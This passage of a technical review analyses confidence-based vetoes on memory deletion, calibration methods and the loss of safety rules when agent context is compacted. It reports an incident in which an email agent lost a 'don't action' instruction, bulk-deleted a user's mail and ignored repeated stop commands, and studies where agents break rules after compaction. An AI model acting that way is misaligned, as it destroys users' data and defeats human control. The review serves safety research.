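If these were deletions, the 0.9 threshold at the halfway point would block 93 of 100 proposals, and memory would likely stagnate. At the end of the run, the same threshold would be much more selective but would still let 15 failures through. No threshold can block an error made at 100% confidence without blocking every proposal.

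Li and colleagues found that restarting a task when the agent's final confidence was low worked better than interrupting the agent partway. But a restart does not bring back a deleted file, so a veto based on the more reliable final score would require the clean-up step to hold its proposed deletions until the whole review is finished.

### Scores that rank errors the wrong way round

An AUROC below 0.5 makes a score worse than useless for a veto, because the score tends to indicate more confidence in wrong decisions than in correct ones. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use and on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Token-probability scores did worst. Of 240 combinations of score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, and for 21 of them the whole 95% interval was below 0.5.

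These scores changed direction between settings, so a developer could not fix them by simply reversing them. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest geometric-mean token probability of any step in the run had an AUROC of 0.72 on the shop tasks and 0.24 on the telecom tasks. The rule for combining probabilities also mattered. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, averaging the sequence probability over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, and combining the same probabilities with a different rule gave 0.228.

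The other signals did better on average, but not in every test. P(True) scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on the tool-use benchmark but as low as 0.23 on the airline tasks. Using a judge model to compare the outcomes of repeated runs scored 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but only 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on the telecom tasks, where 11% of runs succeeded. When repeated runs fail in the same way, their agreement can look like confidence. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain because the airline set has only 50 tasks and many of the intervals are wide.

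One of Bouchard and Chauhan's smaller tests is closer to a deletion gate. They held the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action, as a gate might resample a single delete command. The best AUROC was 0.588. They warn that using any of these signals as a safety gate without validating it for the model and domain could give false assurance.

### How tools and evidence shift confidence

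A clean-up step usually looks things up before it proposes a deletion, and this may make it more confident even when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the mean confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions it got wrong in all three setups they compared: without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and after reinforcement learning to use them.

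| Questions | Tool | No tools | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because search returns noisy evidence, while code gives definite feedback. Looking through old transcripts for mentions of the email rule is similar to search. Checking a timestamp is more like running code, but it only shows when the agent last used the rule. The study used one small model, and larger current models may respond differently.

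Evidence can change what an agent does without changing the confidence it states. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave agents fabricated evidence about things nobody could know. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points, while their decisions moved by 48. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), which studied models playing under hidden information, also found that a model's actions may not match its stated beliefs. This is a reason to enforce the threshold in software outside the model rather than tell the model to hold back when unsure. But doing so doesn't improve the score, and in the fabricated-evidence study the stated probabilities ranked events the agents got right below those they got wrong.

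### What recalibration repairs

Recalibration adjusts scores to better match observed error rates. Li and colleagues point out that any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Such an adjustment can therefore fix scores like the invented A and B from earlier, which ranked deletions perfectly, but not scores like C.

A trained calibrator can do somewhat more, because it combines several signals and may rank cases differently. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with stated confidence across eight benchmarks. Three of them show how uneven the gains can be:

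| Benchmark | ECE, stated | ECE, trained | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error almost disappeared, but the scores barely improved at ranking successful runs above failed ones. On a test that agents usually fail, a calibrator can get a very low expected calibration error (ECE) by giving nearly every run a low chance of success. A veto based on such a score would still block much the same mix of right and wrong deletions, even though the score is accurate on average.

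Something similar may have happened in a study of stored memories. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a remembered claim was wrong from features such as its age, source and consistency with other entries. Calibration cut the ECE from 0.319 to 0.082 and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, from 0.319 to 0.209. The two starting values are identical, as they would be if the raw scores expressed complete certainty about every claim and 31.9% of the claims were wrong. If so, forecasting 31.9% for every claim would have given a Brier score of 0.217, almost as good as the calibrated one. Most of the improvement would then come from getting the average error rate right, and little from distinguishing wrong claims from correct ones.

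Training the model can also improve ranking. Xuan and colleagues used a reward that gives at least 1 point for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Higher stated confidence raises the reward for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. This reduced the ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, both in relative terms. But the method requires access to the model's weights, and the training data consisted of questions with known answers, whereas deletions with known outcomes are scarce.

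### From whole runs to single deletions

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be well calibrated at each step but poorly calibrated over the whole run, because errors at different steps can be related. The total risk depends on whether the errors are independent, as it does with repeated reviews of one entry.

Judging individual steps by a score for the whole run is no safer. The score might correctly indicate that something went wrong during a clean-up without showing that the email rule was the problem. Mao notes that no existing work models how confidence varies by type of action within a run, so there is little basis for assuming that confidence behaves the same way for deletions as for searches or calculations. In experiments by Lin, Lan and colleagues with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence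 did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

There seems to be no published measurement of how well a general-purpose agent's own confidence separates its wrong deletions from its correct ones. Several memory studies come near it:

- Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, inspected a memory store after each new document. The system chose the right operation, such as creating or updating a fact, only 20.1% of the time. The confidence it attached to facts was off by just 0.106 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not test whether low confidence predicted a wrong operation.
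- Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, asked five models for the probability that a store held outdated content relevant to a question, given only a summary of the store. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, but a simple similarity search over the names of entries scored 0.77 to 0.88.
- *Belief Memory* (2026) stores a confidence value with each memory and states that these values are for ranking and updating and are not calibrated probabilities.

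Doubt about an entry is also different from doubt about deleting it. The system in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) deletes memories that stay highly uncertain and have little weight, treating them as noise or outdated information. An uncertainty veto could keep the same memories because their meaning is uncertain.

A direct test of whether confidence predicts wrong deletions would need deletions labelled as right or wrong. *DyadMem* has such labels and reports an unsafe-deletion rate, the share of proposed deletions that are not in the reference set. The rate is undefined if a system proposes no deletions, so a veto that blocks everything can't get a perfect score. Researchers could record any of the six signals for each proposed deletion and calculate the signal's AUROC for predicting which deletions are wrong.

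The closest existing test of an uncertainty veto is in *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), which estimates how useful a memory is by intervening on what the agent retrieves. The uncertainty here is the statistical error of that estimate, not a model's confidence. The gated version evicts a memory only when the estimate is confidently unfavorable, while the ungated version fills its quota of evictions regardless. The study compared two ways of estimating usefulness, one based on which memories retrieval exposed to the agent and one at the level of the whole store:

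| Estimate and rule | Evicted | Needed memories destroyed | Destroyed per 100 evicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, gated | 116 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Exposure, ungated | 300 | 27 | 9.0 |
| Store-level, gated | 138 | 15 | 10.9 |
| Store-level, ungated | 300 | 35 | 11.7 |

With the exposure estimate, the gate cut wrong deletions from 27 to 6, mostly by evicting fewer memories. At the ungated error rate, its 116 evictions would have destroyed about 10 needed memories, so better selection saved only about 4. The store-level gate did hardly any better than evicting fewer memories at random. These results fit the estimates' AUCs of 0.664 and 0.542. Even the lowest error rate, 5.2%, is well above the 2% cut-off calculated earlier for the email rule. In the study, the number of needed memories destroyed did not predict the quality of the agent's answers.

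For 54% of memories there was no usable estimate, so the confidence threshold had nothing to filter. The email rule could easily be one of them, because nobody can estimate the effect of retrieving a memory that the agent never retrieves. To get estimates for some of these memories, the study sometimes withheld ones that the agent always retrieved. This made their effects measurable but did not improve the results, because those memories could then be evicted based on estimates that could be confident but wrong.

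## Safety rules lost when an agent's context is summarized

Compaction replaces an agent's older working text with a summary. The summary can leave out a rule without anything having proposed to delete it, so a veto has nothing to block. Several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens. One also tested a safeguard similar to an uncertainty veto, in which any item that a classifier is unsure how to label is protected.

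### The inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on a user's computer, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and started deleting email in bulk. A screenshot shows her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

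*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The diagnosis comes only from Yue, and she was not sure it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after new orders to stop.

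Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation under controlled conditions. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the working text passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a script then sent a user message such as "continue". The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

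The instruction survived compaction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Unauthorized deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the follow-up message and may contain only 20 different summaries. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore accounts for many of the unauthorized deletions, but an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context.

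*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in seven models, using simulated requests that each broke a rule given earlier in the session. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In a separate test, the rate was 78% after four rounds of compaction.

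One of Chen's rules forbade email to anyone outside the company, much like the consultant's "never email the client without approval". After compaction, the models broke Chen's rule 62% of the time. They broke five such house rules 50% of the time on average, compared with 6% for four general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they often refuse to break them even if the summary omits them, while house rules exist only in the agent's context.

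Chen also edited a summary by hand to check that the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen restored the rule. GLM-5.1 also broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. A developer who tests only the model that acts, not the one that writes the summaries, could therefore miss the problem.

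### How many rules survive a summary

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured how many safety rules were lost when a model shortened the files of standing instructions that developers write for their agents. They took 20 of these files from public GitHub repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten each to half its length, using the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Although the prompt asked the model to keep every safety rule word for word, only 53% of the rules survived one round, and 10% survived five.

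If every rule had an independent 53% chance of surviving each round, about 4% (0.53⁵) would remain after five rounds. In fact, 10% remained, so rounds two to five each kept about 66% of the remaining rules on average. Rules that survived the first summary therefore had better odds in later ones, perhaps because of their wording or their position in the file.

An automated test counted a rule as surviving if its key words appeared in the output. This test can pass a rule whose meaning has changed. Suppose the consultant's rule had been "never email the client without the partner's written approval", and the summary had shortened it to "never email the client without approval". The summary keeps most of the key words, but the assistant might now accept informal approval from anyone.

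To check the automated test, two people labelled a sample of 100 results. In the cases both had labelled, they agreed 96% of the time on whether a rule was preserved or lost (a kappa of 0.92, which corrects for chance agreement). Their joint verdict matched the automated one only 79% of the time. In 28% of the cases the test had marked as preserved, they judged the rule to be weakened, usually because a qualifier was missing. The published human results cover three simple ways of cutting text and the remedy described below, but not the Sonnet summaries. If those summaries also weakened rules, fewer than 53% of rules survived intact.

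Two other details make the 53% less certain. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any output that exceeded its length target before scoring it, so some rules may have been lost to the cut rather than the summary. They also report inconsistent survival rates for four language models after one round, with 45% to 53% in the main results but 19% to 42% in the list of limitations.

The figures also don't apply to every rule in Claude Code itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software re-reads the main instruction file from disk after each compaction, so rules in that file come back in full. Instructions given only in conversation can be lost, and rules tied to particular folders or file types can disappear until the agent next opens a matching file. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must persist into the main file. If the consultant had typed the email rule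 into the chat and nobody had saved it, the rule could be lost in the way that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. Their agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. These three rules appeared only once, in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

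The share of rules that survive one compaction varies widely between tests:

| Material | Rules kept |
|---|---|
| Real coding sessions (Claude Code users) | 81% |
| Program-rebuilding task, three models | 69% |
| Configuration files, Sonnet 4.6 | 53% |
| Rules inserted into long conversations, average of several compactors | 17% |

The first two rows come from Salle and colleagues. The last comes from Wang and colleagues, who mostly used smaller open-weight models. Rule survival also depends on the length of the text and of the summary. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, about 90% of rules survived when the text was only 10,000 tokens long. In Chen's tests, survival fell from 88% to 23% as the summary limit dropped from 300 words to 15.

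The 81% average for real sessions also combines very different results for different kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and a prohibition is needed only to continue it correctly. An agent can also recover a forgotten feature from the files it has already written, but it usually has nothing from which to recover a forgotten prohibition. Clean-up based on use is unsafe for the email rule for the same reason.

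### Copying rules unchanged

Zerhoudi and colleagues' remedy, TypeCompact, decides item by item what the compaction may alter. It works in five steps:

1. A classifier labels each item as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a record of a past event. It does this once, when the item enters the index.
2. The system multiplies the probability that the item is a constraint by a weight for its source, from 1.5 for system messages down to 0.6 for retrieved documents. If the result reaches a threshold, or if the classifier abstains because it is unsure, the item is protected. Likely procedures are protected as well.
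3. If the protected items alone exceed the length limit, the system returns "unsafe" instead of a summary.
4. Otherwise it copies the protected items unchanged and uses the remaining space for shortened beliefs and preferences, with placeholders for past events.
5. A verifier checks that the core of each constraint, such as "never" plus its object, appears in the output. It restores anything missing if there is room, and otherwise returns "unsafe".

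The table shows recall, the share of constraints that survive, when the output is limited to 50%, 25% or 10% of the original length. MaRS-FL is Zerhoudi and colleagues' own version of an earlier system that scores all types of item on one usefulness scale.

| Length allowed | TypeCompact | MaRS-FL | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

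The perfect score at 50% counts only constraints that the classifier had labelled as such. TypeCompact copies those unchanged, so it can lose one only when the protected text doesn't fit. The score therefore shows that the copying works, but not that the classifier found every rule. MaRS-FL did almost as well at 50%, so separate protection for constraints made a large difference only when space was tight. Protecting constraints also meant losing more beliefs and preferences. At 50%, TypeCompact kept only about half of them, while methods that simply cut the text kept 63% to 78%.

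Zerhoudi and colleagues then tested whether agents perform better with the rules that TypeCompact keeps. In the medical test, an agent had to decide whether to refuse or proceed in each of 200 scenarios that included official drug warnings. The retail and airline tests simulated customer service under a company policy. "Truncated" means that only the start of the text was kept.

| Tasks passed | TypeCompact | Truncated | Full text |
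|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Retail | 37.7% | 29.2% | 28.6% |
| Airline | 26.5% | 15.4% | 34.2% |

In the medical test, TypeCompact beat a summary written by Sonnet, which passed 92.5%, but did no better than truncation. It beat truncation in the retail test, where its version of the policy had 1,136 tokens and the truncated one had 669. The extra text may explain some of that gain, but not all of it, because the full policy was even longer, at 1,338 tokens, and scored lower. Most of the improvement came from the smallest of the three models, which may have had trouble finding the relevant rules in the full policy. In the airline test, TypeCompact beat truncation with slightly less text, 647 tokens against 718, so extra length can't explain that gain.

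Two simpler schemes also preserve rules without relying on the summarizer. Chen's software stored each rule separately and re-inserted it word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any rules to a list, which the software attached to the summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules. On two-choice questions about what to do next, it raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Like TypeCompact, both schemes protect only the rules that have been identified as rules.

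### Protecting items when the classifier is unsure

TypeCompact's second step can abstain, which is the closest thing to an uncertainty veto in these studies. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this abstention in a multi-stage classifier. Hand-written patterns handle the obvious cases, such as sentences containing "never" or "must not". A lightweight model compares the remaining items with labelled examples, and those it scores below 0.55 confidence go to the language model gpt-5.4-mini. If confidence is still below 0.40, the system protects the item as a constraint.

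Here the doubt is about an item's type, such as rule or preference, not whether the agent can do without it. The effect is much the same, since doubt still keeps the item from being lost.

On a test set of 200 items, the classifier had a recall of 0.93 without this extra protection and 0.90 with it. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.80 without the protection and 0.73 with it. Precision is the share of protected items that really are constraints. Zerhoudi and colleagues do not give it for these two versions, but it follows from the other two numbers:

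```
precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

without:  0.80 × 0.93 / (1.86 − 0.80) ≈ 0.70
with:     0.73 × 0.90 / (1.80 − 0.73) ≈ 0.61
```

The rule seems to have made both recall and precision worse. But the test was too small to establish that. Every recall figure published for this test matches a whole number of thirtieths, so the set probably contained 30 constraints. The scores then correspond to these counts:

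| | Constraints caught (of 30) | Other items protected by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 28 | 12 |
| With the rule | 27 | 17 |

The drop in recall amounts to one more missed constraint. Protecting more items can't by itself cause the classifier to miss a constraint, so the extra miss probably comes from some other difference between the two runs, such as random variation in the model's answers. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the standard error at 3 to 5 points and warn that gaps of a few points are not reliable. The rule also had little room to improve recall in this test, because it could have rescued at most two constraints. The five additional false alarms are closer to what we would expect from a protect-if-unsure rule.

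The reference labels are another weakness. They came from gpt-5.4-mini, which is also the last stage of the classifier, so the recall figures partly measure the model's consistency with its own labels. A person who relabelled the 200 items agreed with the model's labels on 95% of decisions about whether an item was a constraint. Against the human labels, gpt-5.4-mini alone had a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.77. There is no comparison with human labels for the version with the extra protection.

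### Rules that look like ordinary facts

A second test suggests a likely reason why protecting uncertain items may not help much. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules and rephrased each in four grammatical forms. The language-model classifiers recognized every rule phrased as a command, a conditional or a passive sentence, but often missed rules phrased as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Recall on the plain statements was 0.62 for gpt-5.4-mini, 0.52 for the multi-stage classifier and 0 for the hand-written patterns.

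The email rule could take this form too. "The partner signs off all client emails" restricts the assistant just as much as "never email the client without approval", but it reads like a description of how the office works. A classifier can correctly label the sentence a statement of fact, with confidence well above 0.40, without detecting that the agent needs it to avoid a mistake. The protection would then never apply. Zerhoudi and colleagues don't report the classifier's confidence on the rules it missed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

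Such phrasing is common where mistakes have serious consequences. Plain statements made up about half of 564 safety sentences from official drug labels and 61% of 36 legal clauses. Commands made up less than a quarter of each set.

Zerhoudi and colleagues' solution, SafetyMargin, asks a different question: if this item were missing, would some action become unsafe? In their notation, K is the whole store, i the item and a an action the agent might take:

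```
margin(i) = largest value over all a of
            [ P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K) ]
```

If removing the allergy note would make prescribing amoxicillin much more dangerous, the margin is large, regardless of how the note is phrased. gpt-5.4-mini estimates the margin in one call as a number between 0 and 1, and the system treats any note that scores above 0.5 as a constraint. This raised recall on plain statements from 0.62 to 0.90, but recall on the other three forms fell by 4 to 10 points, so the average over all four rose only from 0.91 to 0.93.

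The formula is useful for stored constraints because it uses the most dangerous possible action, however unlikely the agent is to take it. Four months without any client email would therefore not lower the email rule's score. The formula also estimates the harm from losing an item, which is closer to the value estimate in the original veto proposal than to a measure of doubt. But the estimate is still one model's judgment and can be wrong even when the model is confident. In the medical test, SafetyMargin missed nine items in the agent's full instructions, and TypeCompact did not protect them.

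### When the protected text does not fit

A system that protects every doubtful item will eventually run out of space. TypeCompact needs room for all constraints and procedures at full length. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the densest 1.4% of configurations, where these two types take up more than 40% of the content. With half the original length available, TypeCompact returned "unsafe" for 28% of them, or about 0.4% of all configurations, and kept every labelled constraint in the rest. With the verifier switched off, it reported perfect recall on the same dense configurations but dropped an average of 57% of the constraints.

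The problem is probably more common at tighter limits. In a hand-labelled sample of 2,000 items, 12.3% were constraints and 28.7% were procedures. If items of all types are about equally long, the protected text takes up 41% of a typical store. It fits into half the original length but not a quarter, even if the classifier protects nothing by mistake. That would explain why TypeCompact kept only 71% of procedures at the 25% limit and 47% at the 10% limit.

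A developer who gets an "unsafe" result at least knows to allow more space, accept the loss of some rules, or split the store into parts and load only the part that a task needs. Zerhoudi and colleagues' tool for splitting copies each rule into every part where it applies. In a test on 200 configurations, the copying added no length to the median configuration and 14.5% to the total length on average, but it more than tripled the length of the worst one.

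TypeCompact also has no step for retiring a rule. The classifier runs only once per item, and the verifier checks only that constraints are still there. If the consultant withdrew the email rule, the system would copy it through every later compaction until something else removed it.

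## A calibrated deletion gate for clinical memory

A memory system for patient records must constantly retire facts, because doses change, conditions resolve and new test results replace old ones. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) presents STAM, a system that does this in two stages. It first moves outdated facts to a history store, and a separate deletion gate then decides which of them to remove permanently.

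This gate seems to be the closest published system to an uncertainty veto. It blocks a deletion unless a trained classifier rates the entry as almost certainly safe to delete, using a threshold set from labelled examples. The main difference is that the classifier scores the text of a memory, whereas Sun and colleagues proposed measuring uncertainty about the agent's own decision or value estimate.

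### Moving outdated facts to history

When a new entry reaches the record, a language model splits it into single facts, links each one to related facts in the store, and looks for older facts the new ones may affect. If a doctor raises a patient's insulin dose, STAM moves the old dose from the active store to the history store, along with the reason for the change and a link to the new dose. The links also help STAM find less obvious effects. For example, stopping a drug can make the plan for monitoring it obsolete, even if the two notes share few words.

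The data for the gate came from *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 20 synthetic patients who each talk to a doctor about 100 times over a year. The patients' histories include planted allergies and drug contraindications, which a health agent must never lose. The benchmark also gives an idea of how far accuracy falls when an agent keeps too much. When Wang and colleagues added about 200 conversations per patient on general health topics and relatives' illnesses, average accuracy fell for all 13 methods they tested. For Letta, the best of the dedicated memory systems, it fell from 51.2% to 41.6%.

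On this benchmark, STAM's first stage caught only 53.9% of the cases in which a new fact replaced an old one, and its false archival rate was 7.6%. The gate checks only the history store, so it can't remove an outdated fact still in the active store, but it could delete a current fact that STAM archived by mistake.

### Three labels, two of them protected

To train and test the gate, Haghifam and colleagues needed examples of memories that are safe to delete. They grouped memories into 7,073 concept types and had a language model label each type after reading the concept and up to three example memories.

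| Label | Meaning | Types | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to forget | Resolved, and not expected to affect future reasoning | 2,849 | 40.3% |
| Uncertain | Impossible to classify safely from the content alone | 3,715 | 52.5% |
| Never forget | Still relevant, although historical | 509 | 7.2% |

The gate protects uncertain types as well as never-forget ones. For example, an old report of shortness of breath may be trivial, or may be the baseline a doctor needs two years later. As in the original veto proposal, uncertainty counts against deletion. But here the uncertainty comes from the model that wrote the labels, and the gate doesn't measure it again when a deletion is proposed.

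The classifier is a small text-embedding model with an extra output layer. It learned to give high scores to safe-to-forget memories and low scores to everything else, so a low score can mean that a memory matters or that its importance is unclear. Its input is only the concept and the memory, not the rest of the patient's record.

### Deriving the cut-off

The gate deletes an archived memory if its score reaches a cut-off. A lower cut-off clears more clutter but also deletes more protected memories. Haghifam and colleagues chose the cut-off with a conformal method from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). The method uses labelled examples to set a cut-off that keeps an average error rate below a chosen level, if future cases resemble those examples.

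The method needs a loss between 0 and 1 for each labelled example. The examples here are 1,119 concept types that Haghifam and colleagues held back from training. For a protected type, the loss is the share of its memories that the gate would delete, so a type that loses three of its ten memories has a loss of 0.3. For a safe-to-forget type, the loss is always zero. The method then picks the smallest cut-off that satisfies

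```
(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01
```

where n is the number of types. With n = 1,119, the total loss may not exceed 0.01 × 1,120 − 1 = 10.2. The gate could delete every memory of ten protected types, or a tenth of the memories of 102 types, and still pass. The smallest cut-off that passed was 0.988.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next type the gate will meet, whose loss nobody knows yet. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues works like this:

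1. Suppose we did know the next type's loss, and chose the smallest cut-off at which the average loss over all 1,120 types was at most 1%.
2. If the next type resembles the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,120. Its expected loss at this cut-off is therefore their average, which is at most 1%.
3. In reality we don't know its loss, so the formula assumes the worst possible value, 1. This can only leave the cut-off where it was or raise it.
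4. A higher cut-off never deletes more memories, so the expected loss is still at most 1%.

"Resembles" has an exact meaning here. The types must be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 1,120 types is equally probable.

The extra 1 also sets a minimum number of examples. Even if the gate makes no errors in calibration, 1/(n + 1) must be at most 0.01, so calibration needs at least 99 types. The earlier calculation for needed entries that face 100 independent reviews gave an error rate of 0.02% per review. Using that rate as the bound would require at least 4,999 types.

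The proof doesn't require the scores to be calibrated, and the classifier's scores don't seem to be. If they were true probabilities, at least 98.8% of the memories above the 0.988 cut-off would be safe to forget, and deleting all 445 of those in the calibration set would cause about five wrong deletions at most. In fact, only 400 (90%) were safe to forget, so 45 deletions would have been wrong.

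### What the 1% bound covers

The bound applies to the average loss over concept types. Haghifam and colleagues point out that it doesn't limit the risk from deleting any particular memory or the share of deletions that are wrong, and that it doesn't guarantee medical safety.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular cut-off can do worse. In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests, a model marked growths in images of the gut, and the target was to miss no more than 10% of their area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the target.

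The bound fails if future memories differ too much from the calibration set. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested thresholds set on one dataset by applying them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. STAM's gate was calibrated and tested on the same synthetic benchmark, so a hospital would have to label its own records and set a new threshold.

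The gate's most serious limitation is that it depends entirely on labels no clinician has checked. Random mistakes in the labels may do little harm. *IntroConformal* (2026), which applies a similar threshold to claims a model makes about images, tested this by flipping 15% of the calibration labels at random. The system then withheld 77.1% of its output instead of 25.0%, and its error rate fell. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can make a lax threshold look safe.

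STAM's design makes systematic mistakes likely to go unnoticed. If the labelling model mislabels old kidney readings as safe to forget, the classifier learns from these labels and gives such readings high scores, so the gate deletes them. The formula then counts their deletion as zero loss.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found evidence of this problem in a system that flags errors in medical summaries. When they added label errors that matched the scoring model's own mistakes, the share of documents with a missed false statement rose to 27% on one dataset, above the 15% target. They also compared a language model's labels with those of two clinicians on 15 notes from doctor–patient conversations. The target was to leave no more than 15% of important omissions unflagged. The system left 3.3% unflagged by the model's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. The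 sample is small, but whether the system met its target depended on which clinician's labels were used.

### What the gate deleted

Haghifam and colleagues applied the cut-off of 0.988 to 8,418 archived memories. The gate deleted 562 of them, or 2.3% of the whole store, and 92.9% of these deletions were correct according to the labels. It deleted 16.1% of the safe-to-forget memories and 0.3% of the never-forget memories, or 2 of 617. The other wrong deletions, about 38, were of memories labelled uncertain.

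The deleted memories included a temporary humidifier setting, a dry throat and a plan for when to eat soup. The gate protected some similar-looking memories that fell just below the cut-off but could serve as baselines, such as a six-minute walking distance and a breathing machine's pressure setting. It also kept some apparently trivial entries, including advice about pillow position.

Haghifam and colleagues tested whether the deletions did any harm by having a model answer the same 496 questions before and after them. Twenty answers improved and 14 got worse, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This rules out a large loss of quality but not a small one. With 34 changed answers, the test would have detected harm only if at least 24 had got worse, a net loss of 14 answers or 2.8 percentage points. Losing the two never-forget memories would also have had no effect on the score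 if neither came up in the questions, however important they were.

### How an average hides losses in a rare class

Haghifam and colleagues also calibrated a looser gate with the same 1% bound. It counted only never-forget deletions as losses, so it could delete uncertain memories freely. The cut-off dropped from 0.988 to 0.106. In the calibration set, the looser gate deleted 72.5% of safe-to-forget memories, compared with 11.1% for the strict one, but it also deleted 23.4% of never-forget memories.

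It could do this and still satisfy the bound because never-forget types are rare. They make up 7.2% of all types, and every other type counts as zero loss. If the average over all types is 1%, the average among never-forget types can be as high as

```
0.01 / 0.072 ≈ 0.14
```

or about 14%. The figure of 23.4% is higher still because it counts memories, while the bound gives each type equal weight. Suppose that nine never-forget types have one memory each and a tenth has 11. If the gate deletes those 11 and nothing else, the loss is 10% by type but 55% by memory.

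The strict gate's bound is also diluted, though less. About 60% of types are protected, so a 1% average loss over all types allows an average loss of about 1.7% among protected types. The formula allows that loss to fall entirely on never-forget types, where it could again reach 14%. In calibration, the strict gate deleted only 4 of 423 never-forget memories, or 0.9%. The bound alone would have allowed far more, so this result depends on the classifier giving such memories low scores.

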